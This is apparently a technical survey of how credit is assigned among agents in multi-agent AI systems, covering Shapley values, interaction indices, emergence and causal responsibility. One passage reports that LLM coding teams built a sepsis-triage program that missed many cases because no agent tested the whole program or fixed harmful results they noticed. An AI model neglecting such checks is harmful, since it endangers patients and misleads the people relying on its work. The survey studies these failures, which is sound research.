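*FairFRESH* (2026) tests Shapley values on a household food recommender whose components can be removed. The components' Shapley values had a correlation of 0.763 with the losses from removing each component, compared with 0.597 for Banzhaf values. Some of this agreement follows from the definition of the Shapley value, which includes the loss from removing a component as one of the terms it averages. The paper notes that the test and the value function remove components in the same way, so the result shows agreement with the system's own removal behaviour, not causal faithfulness in a stronger sense.

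The component responsible for fairness had a Shapley value of 0.064 and a Banzhaf value of 0.007. The paper infers from this gap that the component lowers the system's performance in some coalitions of intermediate size and that its positive contribution comes from the smallest and largest ones. This inference requires both values.

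## Emergent behaviour and the joint effects of agents

Researchers call the behaviour of a multi-agent system emergent for at least three reasons. It may be a striking large-scale pattern, such as a polarized network. It may be an effect that several agents produce together but no smaller group of them produces. Or it may be a property of the whole system that predicts what happens next better than the system's parts do. The sense a researcher has in mind determines what assigning a share to each agent can explain.

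*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* uses "emergence" to mean large-scale patterns such as polarization, information cascades and market panics, and examines which agents drove them and when they turned. Such patterns can arise without any interaction between agents. If a million users each post slightly more about a storm, traffic surges even if nobody reads anyone else's posts, and a list of each user's contribution describes the surge completely.

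Shapley shares explain less when a pattern has a tipping point. Suppose a post spreads through a network of 100 identical agents once k of them have reposted it unprompted. By symmetry, each agent's Shapley share of the spread is 1/100, whether k is 5 or 95. The shares therefore don't show that far fewer agents are needed to start the spread when k is 5.

### What the shares discard

The Shapley value reduces the 2ⁿ − 1 values of the nonempty coalitions to n shares, which for ten agents turns 1,023 numbers into 10. The joint effects keep all the information, because every nonempty coalition has one. In the notation of Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, the joint effect of a set S is

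a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S. For two agents, this is the pair's value minus what each achieves alone. For the team of a researcher, a coder and a reviewer, the joint effect of all three is 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.1, leaving out the coalitions worth 0. The Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the agents that produce it:

| Joint effect | Size | Researcher | Coder | Reviewer |
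|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | – |
| Researcher and coder | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
| Coder and reviewer | 0.2 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.183 | 0.683 | 0.133 |

The researcher solves nothing alone, so its share consists entirely of joint effects. But three agents that never interact, and separately solve 18.3%, 68.3% and 13.3% of the tasks, would have the same shares. If emergence means joint effects, the shares do not show whether emergence occurred.

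Shapley values lose the most information when agents interfere with each other. Suppose agents A and B can each repair a program alone, but their repairs are incompatible, so the program fails if both work on it. Then v(A) = v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 0. Each agent adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so both Shapley values are 0. Two idle agents would get the same values, although A and B can each turn failure into success or success into failure. The conflict that explains the failure appears only in the joint effect, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) = 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

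A negative joint effect can come from redundancy as well as conflict. If either agent can do the task alone and the two don't interfere, the joint effect is −1, because adding up their separate successes counts the same success twice. A developer can tell redundancy from conflict by checking whether the pair does worse than the better agent alone.

The Semantic Shapley Value also uses joint effects. For the 10-point diagnosis that A and B can supply together or C can supply alone, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* assigns 10 points to A and B jointly, 10 to C, and −10 to all three jointly so that the diagnosis isn't counted twice. But adding an agent can never lower the total in this method, so it can represent duplicated work but not two repairs that break each other.

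Joint effects also depend on the scale of the outcome measure. Suppose a help desk resolves 10 tickets an hour, either of two agents alone raises this to 20, and both together raise it to 40. Each agent alone adds 10 tickets and the pair adds 30, so the joint effect is 10 tickets. If the outcome is measured in doublings instead, each agent adds one and the pair adds two, so there is no joint effect. An analyst should therefore have a reason for the choice of scale before calling a joint effect emergent.

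### Scores for pairs

An obvious repair is to score pairs of agents, or larger sets, as well as individuals. The rules for doing this are called interaction indices. For a pair i and j, they start from

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T),

which measures how much j's presence changes what i adds to a coalition T of other agents. For the researcher and the coder, this is 0.3 if the reviewer is absent and 0.4 if the reviewer is present. The indices differ in how they average over T and in how much they leave for the individuals.

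Grabisch and Roubens's index gives every size of T the same total weight and keeps the ordinary Shapley shares for individuals. The Shapley–Taylor index, when it goes no further than pairs, gives each individual only what it achieves alone and assigns everything else to the pairs. Faith-Shap chooses the scores for individuals and pairs so that, for every coalition, the scores of its members and of the pairs within it add up as closely as possible to its value. It weights the coalitions by size and fits the full team exactly. For the programming team, the three indices give:

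| | Grabisch–Roubens | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.183 | 0 | −0.017 |
| Coder | 0.683 | 0.4 | 0.383 |
| Reviewer | 0.133 | 0 | −0.017 |
| Researcher and coder | 0.35 | 0.333 | 0.35 |
| Coder and reviewer | 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.25 |
| Researcher and reviewer | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.65 | 1 | 1 |

The indices give similar pair scores, but the researcher's own score is positive, zero or slightly negative depending on the index. The Grabisch–Roubens scores add up to more than the team's success rate because the Shapley shares include the pairs' gains, and adding the pair scores counts those gains twice.

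Pair scores can recover most of the information about coalition values that is lost in the shares. Tsai and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is the best additive approximation to the value function under the same weighting of coalitions that Faith-Shap uses. For this team, that approximation is off by 0.317 for one coalition, whereas the Faith-Shap scores predict the value of every coalition to within 0.017. The conflict between the two incompatible repairs also shows up in all three indices, as a pair score of −2.

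In larger groups, however, the indices can differ even on whether two agents help or hinder each other. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people work on a task that nobody can do alone. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 units for every pair in the group. The score for any pair is 0 with Grabisch–Roubens, +0.1 with Shapley–Taylor and −0.091 with Faith-Shap.

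These numbers differ because each method averages the same effects differently. Two people gain 1.9 from each other if nobody else is present, lose 1.1 if one other person is, and lose 0.1 in any larger group. Grabisch–Roubens averages these over the ten possible numbers of other people and gets exactly 0. Shapley–Taylor assigns nothing to individuals, because they produce nothing alone, so it has to spread the whole group's output of 5.5 over its 55 pairs. Faith-Shap gives less weight to the smallest groups, where the gain of 1.9 occurs. Tsai and colleagues consider its result the most sensible, but a developer with a team of eleven can measure the effect in that team, −0.1, directly from only four configurations: the full team, the team without one of the two agents, the team without the other, and the team without both.

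The uniqueness argument for the Shapley value doesn't carry over to these indices. Tsai and colleagues show that once pairs receive scores, many different indices satisfy the natural extensions of efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom. Each index is unique only under a further condition, and the Grabisch–Roubens index also does not satisfy efficiency.

Exact pair scores require the same 2ⁿ coalition values as exact Shapley shares, so for a small team they take no additional runs. For larger teams, analysts have to estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions. Tsai and colleagues scored pairs of words in movie reviews of 15 words each. To bring the average squared error below 0.001, Faith-Shap needed 887 evaluations, Shapley–Taylor 2,781 and Grabisch–Roubens 3,960. Each evaluation was one pass through a small classifier, whereas for a team of agents it is a batch of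 complete runs. Including pairs also raises the number of scores for ten agents from 10 to 55, and pairs still cannot fully represent an effect that requires three agents. Scoring sets of every size would remove that limit but produce as many scores as there are coalition values.

### Information that no agent carries alone

Interaction indices measure how agents affect a score. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose defining emergence in terms of prediction instead. They divide the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundant information), and what only the two together provide (synergistic information). They count behaviour as emergent only if some of this information is synergistic.

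The incompatible repairs are a pure case of synergy. Suppose separate coin tosses decide whether each agent takes part. Knowing whether A takes part doesn't help predict success, which has probability one half either way. Knowing whether each agent takes part determines the outcome, so the pair carries one bit of information about success, while neither agent carries any alone. Relabelling the outcome doesn't change these amounts, so the definition avoids the problem with tickets and doublings.

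But synergy in this sense can occur without a joint effect. If each agent adds 0.5 to the outcome, there is no joint effect. With the same coin tosses, each agent's presence carries half a bit of information about the outcome, and both together carry one and a half bits, so at least half a bit is synergistic. A measure of synergy can therefore indicate emergence when an interaction index is zero.

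*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for such information in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the group keeps overshooting, so success requires agents to react differently from one another. The experiment had 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with a personality for each agent, and personalities plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

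One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses predict it:

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is the information one quantity carries about another. A positive result means the whole predicts better than its parts. A sum can give a positive result even when its terms are unrelated, so Riedl also compared the results with shuffled data and with a baseline in which agents did not coordinate.

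The score was above zero in all three conditions after correction for statistical bias. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce, so the result is evidence about the groups taken together and not about any particular group. A second test found that sets of three agents predicted the group's error reliably only when the agents were told to think about one another. Even then, three agents predicted little more than the best pair among them, so the coordination seems to have come mainly from pairs.

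The groups also succeeded about equally often in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both complementary roles and a common direction. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one simple game, and the pairwise measure of synergy misses effects that require three or more agents.

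An analyst could use the Shapley value to divide up the information that agents provide about the outcome, with v(S) as the amount provided by the agents in S. For the incompatible repairs, each agent would get half a bit. This shows that both agents matter, which their ordinary Shapley shares of 0 hide, but it does not show whether they help or harm, or that neither agent is informative without the other.

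Information decomposition has the same difficulty as the interaction indices. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that researchers have proposed several measures of redundancy, that some of the conditions behind them are incompatible, and that none is best for every purpose. The full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources. The analyst must also choose the parts, the outcome and the time between observations, so a claim of emergence depends on these choices, much as a Shapley share depends on its value function.

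### Collective bias among identical agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes behaviour that single agents do not show. In each round of its naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 choose a name each, gaining points if the names match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters but is not told that it belongs to a population. Populations still settled on a common name, and some names became the common one much more often than others.

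When choosing between the names Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first encounter, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But populations of these agents favoured M so strongly that even a population that had fully agreed on Q later switched to M with no outside pressure.

Shapley shares cannot explain this bias. The agents are copies of one model and meet at random, so by symmetry each receives 1/24 of the bias over many runs. This division is fair, but it would be the same if the population favoured Q instead.

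This happens because of how agents respond to their history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, and each success with M made further successes more likely. The individual agents are therefore unbiased only in that they have no preference before the game starts. In some other cases, agents do start with a preference. When every letter of the alphabet was available, single agents already preferred A, and populations always settled on it.

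In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's response probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate the game. The simulations agreed closely with populations of real language-model agents. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create a new one. With one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred the first word, but populations of six or more favoured the second. In a Shapley calculation, this reversal would be visible in the values of the smaller coalitions but not in the agents' equal shares. For large populations, Flint and colleagues could usually predict the winning word from equations based only on a single agent's responses.

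Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents really develop these conventions. They argue that the result looks the same as if the models were reproducing what they had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the strength and direction of the bias differ from model to model. Knowledge of the game could well explain why agents agree on a name, but it explains less convincingly why different models favour different names.

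The links between agents can matter as much as their responses. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated 1,000 copies of a small open model deciding whether to share a political post. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions that included the number of contacts closely matched the simulated cascades and their tipping points, while predictions that ignored it failed.

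Agents' shares in such a network would differ because some agents have many more contacts than others. These shares could show which positions mattered, but not how agents in those positions responded. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) similarly argues that tests of isolated agents cannot reveal biases that depend on who is connected to whom. The success of Baumann and Starnini's predictions suggests that testing single agents is still useful if researchers test them in the situations they will meet in the network.

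Group performance can differ even when the agents' responses are almost the same and only their grouping changes. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in a group in one condition and varied within the group in the other. Across all the groups, the two conditions used exactly the same prompts. With two of the models, the agents also chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, yet the groups completed markedly different amounts of work. The difference came from whether agents in the same group made the same choice at the same time, which is a relation between agents and not an action by any one of them.

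### Checks that nobody makes

Teams with a common task can fail in a similar way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders, all using the same model in each comparison. The single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could meet both the detection target and the cost limit in the instructions. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and at most about 5 with the remaining two.

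Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Coders in a team were less likely to test the complete program or to fix a harmful result they noticed. The gap averaged 24.1 points across the five models. It fell to 3.9 points when the analysis adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

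This is fairly strong evidence, with two reservations. The language model that identified the behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

Removing the coders one at a time would not reveal this cause, because testing the whole program was not part of any module. Each coder's share would mostly reflect how much the program needed the one module that coder wrote. An analyst could instead treat each coder's possible intervention as a player. If any one of the eight could have found and fixed the problem, each would get one eighth of the avoidable harm.

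That may be a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it does not show how to repair the team. In the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that they were responsible for safety did not close the gap. Making one of them the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, although the results were uneven with two models. Since the coders all ran on the same model, it did not matter which one had the job.

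*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different users. In one environment, researchers shared a computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent, the group achieved 30% if the agents could exchange messages and 7% if they could not.

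A Shapley calculation over the separate agents cannot measure the gap between 64% and 30%, because the single agent that serves everyone is not one of their coalitions. The gap comes from how the system assigns agents to users, which is the same in every coalition. The shares would also reveal little about agents that did nothing. As these teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Having so many passive agents probably contributed to the poor result, but a passive agent's share is 0 if removing it changes nothing.

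### Rules and links as players

Nothing in the Shapley formula requires the players to be agents. A rule, a role or a communication link can be a player if the analyst can switch it on and off. The sepsis experiment already contains such a game. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a safety lead and a written safety specification, separately and together, and estimated the gain over the ordinary team:

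| Rules in force | Gain in detection rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Safety document | 0.152 |
| Safety lead | 0.264 |
| Both | 0.318 |

The Shapley shares are 0.215 for the lead and 0.103 for the document. Their joint effect is −0.098, so their effects overlap. This is a little surprising, because Srinivasan and colleagues found that the two work differently. The lead makes testing and repair more likely, while the document seems to make agents more cautious in their own modules. The overlap could arise because a detection rate that is already high has less room to rise, or it could be statistical noise. These shares are still more useful to a developer than shares for the eight coders, because they concern things the developer can change.

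Links can be players in the same way, with v(L) as the outcome when only the links in L are open. Their value depends strongly on the setting. In the experiments of Paliskara and colleagues, letting Opus 5 agents exchange messages raised the result for the shared computing budget from 7% to 30%. In a simulated clinic, where agents booked urgent appointments for patients, messaging lowered the success rate from 81.0% to 69.5%. The clinic's agents could already leave information in shared patient notes, so they needed a separate channel less.

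The best rule also varied by environment. In the clinic, telling agents to book urgent patients instead of offering alternatives, and to act on information from other callers, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent serving everyone. In a third environment, agents placed group orders, often before reading another user's request. When payment was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the runs were simply repeated. Letting only a lead agent pay brought this to 47.4%, barely better than repetition, so a lead agent that is valuable in one system may add almost nothing in another.

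An analyst who treats rules as the players still has to make choices. One is the baseline for a missing rule, which could be no instruction or a different instruction. Another is which rules to include, since a system could have had endlessly many, whereas its agents are easy to count. A share assigned to a safety lead that never existed describes a possible improvement, and it explains the original failure only to someone who thinks the team should have had a safety lead.

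If agents and rules are players in the same game, a rule's share also depends on how finely the analyst divides the agents. When nine agents and one rule are all essential, the rule gets one tenth of the credit, but it gets half if the agents count as a single player. Comparisons are clearer when the analyst keeps the agents fixed while comparing rules, and the rules fixed while comparing agents.

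In the naming game, the most informative players would probably be the agents' responses to particular histories. An analyst could take the stored probabilities that Flint and colleagues used, make the response to one history the mirror image of the response to its opposite, and measure how much of the population's bias disappears. Repeating this for different combinations of histories would give each response a share of the bias. The simulations would take little compute because they would not call a language model. However, each change would also alter the histories that agents encounter later in the game.

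## Order, reaction and causal responsibility

Removing an agent from a run changes what the other agents see, so the analyst must decide how they behave without it. They can either repeat their logged actions, even if those no longer make sense (a frozen replay), or decide afresh (a responsive re-run). This choice is separate from what replaces the removed agent, and it can change the shares just as much. Lu and colleagues ran each reduced team afresh, while Tang and colleagues, in their study of extreme events, replayed the retained actions as recorded.

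### A cascade and a backup

Suppose agent A posts a false claim and three followers copy it. The outcome measure is the fraction of the four agents that post the claim, which is 1 here. In a frozen replay, every agent present posts the claim even if A is absent, so v(S) = |S|/4 and each agent's Shapley share is 1/4. In a responsive re-run, the followers have nothing to copy if A is absent, so v(S) is |S|/4 for coalitions that include A and 0 for all others. A follower then adds 1/4 if it joins after A and nothing if it joins before. Its share is therefore 1/8, and A gets the remaining 5/8.

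Suppose there are only two agents, A and B. A posts the claim and B stays silent, but B would have posted it if A had not. The outcome is 1 if the claim appears. In a frozen replay, B repeats its silence, so A gets all the credit. In a responsive re-run, either agent alone produces the claim, so each gets 1/2.

| | Cascade: A | Cascade: each follower | Backup: A | Backup: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
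| Shapley share, frozen replay | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley share, responsive re-run | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out score, responsive re-run | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

In the cascade, frozen replay suits a moderator who deletes posts after the event. Deleting any one of the four posts, including A's, which came first, lowers the count by a quarter. A moderator who can suspend one account in advance needs the leave-one-out score from a responsive re-run, because suspending A prevents all four posts. A's Shapley share of 5/8 matches neither result. The Shapley value divides credit for the spread of the claim among the agents, and A receives part of the credit for the followers' posts because they would not have posted without A.

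In the backup case, frozen replay identifies the agent that posted the claim in this run. The leave-one-out score of 0 correctly indicates that removing A would not have kept the claim off the network. The equal shares describe the system rather than this run, because both agents are prone to post the claim and a developer has to fix both. These results answer different questions, as do the results of removing and replacing an orchestrator. Zhang makes the same point about training, where changing the reference action or the rule for continuing the run defines a different kind of credit.

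Frozen replay evaluates runs that could never happen, such as one in which three agents copy a post that nobody wrote. A responsive re-run avoids this, but the models' randomness can also change the outcome.

### Putting causes before effects

The Shapley value gives every joining order the same weight, including those in which the followers join before the agent they copied. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige let the analyst choose the weights:

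φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(i and the players before i in π) − v(the players before i in π) ],

where the sum runs over all orders π and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the Shapley value. Any other weights keep efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom but generally break symmetry. To favour root causes, the analyst uses only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. To favour immediate causes, the analyst reverses this.

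Frye and his co-authors developed the method for the features of a single model. In one experiment, a neural network used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network relied on more directly.

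The reverse order can test for discrimination. In two synthetic university admissions datasets, women applied more often to one department and men to the other. In the second dataset, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. Placing department before gender gave gender a value of about 0 in the first dataset but not in the second. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases.

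A third experiment shows a drawback of relying on order. A network used one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps, to judge whether a patient was having a seizure. With the steps in time order, the asymmetric values fell to about a hundredth after the first 25. Yet each recording was an arbitrary snapshot of a longer period, so no part of it was inherently more informative than another. The early steps got the credit because the later ones repeated the same information. Similarly, if several agents in a team made the same point, the first would get all the credit.

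The credit a root cause gets depends on how agents outside the coalition are treated, as well as on the order in which agents join. If A joins the cascade first and agents outside the coalition post nothing, A adds only its own post, and all four agents get 1/4. In the work on feature attribution, the analyst instead leaves an outside player's value open, and the player behaves as it normally would given what the coalition does. The followers then copy A's post without having joined, so A gets all the credit and they get none.

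### Observing an action or bringing it about

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build causal knowledge into the value function instead of the order. They define v(S) as the expected output after an intervention that sets the features in S to their actual values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The "do" marks the difference between bringing something about and observing it. Seeing a follower post the false claim reveals that A must have posted it. Making a follower post the claim has no effect on A. Suppose A rarely makes such errors, so that the expected outcome is close to 0 before the analyst specifies any action. The cascade then gives these shares:

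| Method | A | Each follower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed actions, all orders (conditional Shapley values) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Observed actions, A first (asymmetric Shapley values) | 1 | 0 |
| Interventions, all orders (causal Shapley values) | 5/8 | 1/8 |

With observed actions, any one post is enough to predict all four, so the agents look interchangeable. The causal shares equal those from the responsive re-run because the posts that a coalition causes by intervention are exactly the posts that the full group loses when that coalition is removed. Two games related in this way always have the same Shapley values.

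Causal Shapley values also separate direct from indirect effects. A's own post contributes 1/4 to its share, and the posts that its example prompted contribute the other 3/8. The followers' shares are entirely direct because nobody copies them.

Heskes and colleagues' main example is predicting bicycle rentals in Washington. Two days, one in October and one in December, were both about 13 degrees and had similar predicted rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Shapley values that ignore causal relations explained both predictions mainly by the temperature, although 13 degrees is cold for October and warm for December. Asymmetric Shapley values mostly credited the season, because it affects the temperature, while causal Shapley values credited both. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation here, but say asymmetric values may be better when events have a clear order in time, since people tend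 to blame the root cause.

They also found that asymmetric values can be unstable. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1, and its output for the pair being explained is 1. The average output is 1/2, so the two inputs split the remaining 1/2 and get 1/4 each. If the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second, the data don't change, but the first input's asymmetric value falls to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2. Someone analyzing agents could easily make this mistake by treating speaking order as causal order when the second agent never read the first one's message.

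The package *shapr* (2025) computes both kinds of value. The user supplies at least a partial causal order. For causal values, the user also states whether features on the same level share a hidden common cause. This information is usually easier to get for a team of agents than for census data, because the developer decided which agents read whose messages. In an open simulation, where agents choose what to read, the analyst would have to work it out from the logs.

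### Effects that pass through other agents

An agent's Shapley share combines the effects of everything it did. An analyst may instead want to know how one action affected the outcome, and how much of that effect came from other agents' reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2023) studies this in a simulated hospital, where an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, that may be because the recommended treatment was better, or because the recommendation would have prompted the clinician to override it.

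Their definition combines frozen and responsive behaviour by comparing three versions of the run:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation, and the run unfolds as it did.
3. The AI makes its actual recommendation, but the clinician acts as in the first version. The AI's later actions are those of the second version.

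The difference in outcome between the third and second versions is the clinician-specific effect. With more agents, the analyst chooses which ones act as they do in the first version and freezes the rest.

This differs from the standard way of tracing effects along causal paths, in which the clinician would respond to a run where the AI's later actions were held fixed. Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and intervenes only when the patient is critical. An early treatment can still affect when the patient becomes critical, and therefore what the clinician does later. The agent-specific effect includes this influence, but the path-based measure that Triantafyllou and his co-authors use for comparison is always 0 for such a clinician.

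The analysis covered single actions in failed simulations whose replacement would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The other agent's reactions often mattered a great deal. Even when the clinician mostly trusted the AI, close to 40% of the AI's actions of this kind had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75.

The method estimates what would have happened in the same run if one action had been different. It infers the random factors behind the log, holds them fixed, changes the action and recomputes the rest. Many causal models fit the same observed behaviour but imply different counterfactual outcomes, so the method also ranks each variable's possible values and assumes that a higher random draw never produces a lower-ranked value. In a game with six agents, using the wrong ranking could cause large errors. The need for a ranking is a serious obstacle for language agents,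 because there is no natural way to rank all the messages an agent might write.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, go on to divide the whole effect of an action. They prove that

total effect = effect through all later actions − reverse state-specific effect.

The last term is the change in outcome if the later actions stay as they would be after the alternative action, but its effect on the environment is undone. In one simulated case, replacing the clinician's decision to follow the AI would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. Of this effect, 45.6% passed through the AI's and the clinician's later decisions, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

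They then apply the Shapley value to the first part, with v(S) as the effect that passes through the agents in S. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the agents' separate effects differed from their combined effect by as much as 95%, whereas the Shapley shares add up to the combined effect. As one would expect, the clinician's share fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and it reached 0 when the clinician never overrode the AI.

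One of the experiments includes a language model, which acts as a planner and gives instructions to two actors trained by reinforcement learning to move objects around a grid. In the recorded run, the planner tells both actors to fetch a pink object. When Triantafyllou and colleagues force the second actor to pick up a green one instead, the planner redirects that actor to the green delivery point, and the first actor doesn't react. The Shapley method assigns the entire effect through agents to the second actor and 0 to the planner, although the planner changed its instruction.

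The paper explains that the planner cannot affect the environment directly. This follows from the definition, which fixes every agent's later actions, either as recorded or as they would have been, so a message can no longer change what its reader does. In a team where several agents discuss a problem and one writes the answer, the writer would get the whole effect and the others nothing. These shares are informative about agents that act on a shared world, such as traders in a market, but poorly suited to teams whose members work mainly by talking to each other.

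### Credit for a single message

C3, the method proposed in *The Trace Is the State*, lets a message have its full effect on later agents. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message and has that agent write several alternatives from the same context. Later agents then continue the run from each alternative, usually several times. The credit for a message is the average reward after it minus the average reward after the other alternatives. If four alternatives earn average rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first gets a credit of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

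The current version of C3 keeps the run fixed only up to the message and re-runs everything after it, so later steps can respond to the message. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* instead describes C3 as replay with a fixed continuation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls C3 the only method in its collection that estimates counterfactual credit for single messages, and notes that the computation required grows with the length of the run and the number of messages.

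The credit is accurate in short workflows. In a team of two agents that solve mathematics problems, credit estimated from four continuations per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a separate reference based on 16. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A neural network trained on the same runs to predict each message's value reached only 0.29. In training, C3 raised the team's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit.

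Messages are harder to rank reliably in long chains. To test reliability, the researchers split the continuations in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. For the opening message, the correlation was 0.64 in the team of two and 0.01 in a chain of ten agents. Most of the decline came from smaller differences between the alternative messages, because the first agent in the long chain had little influence on the final answer. A ranking of its messages would therefore mean little even if the team ran many more times.

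C3 also requires the log to contain everything that affects the rest of the run, or a way to resample it. For example, if an agent has already sold its shares, restoring the conversation from before the sale doesn't bring them back. Zhang proves that without the hidden state, it may be impossible to tell from the text of a run even whether an action helped or harmed.

In the backup case, C3 gives A's post a credit of 0, because the claim appears whether A posts it or not. In the cascade, a follower that always copies A also gets 0, because all its alternatives are the same. A's false post gets a credit close to 1 if A usually writes something else. The credits for a run need not add up to any particular total.

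### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Leave-one-out gives A nothing in the backup case, yet most people would say that A's post caused the claim to appear. Philosophers have long known this problem with the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that deals with it. As Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, present it, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

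1. Both the event and the outcome occurred.
2. There is a way of holding some other variables fixed under which changing the event would have prevented the outcome. With those variables fixed and the event unchanged, the outcome must still occur, even if the variables that link the event to the outcome return to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the event is enough to meet the second condition.

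In the backup case, holding B silent, as it actually was, is enough to show that A's post is a cause, because the claim then appears if and only if A posts it. B's silence is not a cause, since no change to it would have kept the claim from appearing.

Chockler and Halpern quantify this as a cause's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables that must differ from their actual values before the outcome depends on the cause. B was in fact silent, so k = 0 for A, and A's degree of responsibility is 1, while B's is 0. The frozen replay, which also keeps B's actual behavior fixed, gives the same values.

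In a famous example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The outcome depends on Suzy's throw only if Billy's throw is also changed, so Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. The 1/2 depends on which imagined situations the analyst allows. The analyst could instead let Billy throw but hold fixed the fact that his rock didn't hit the bottle. Nothing besides Suzy's throw would then need to change, so her degree would be 1, but this supposes that Billy's accurate throw would miss an intact bottle.

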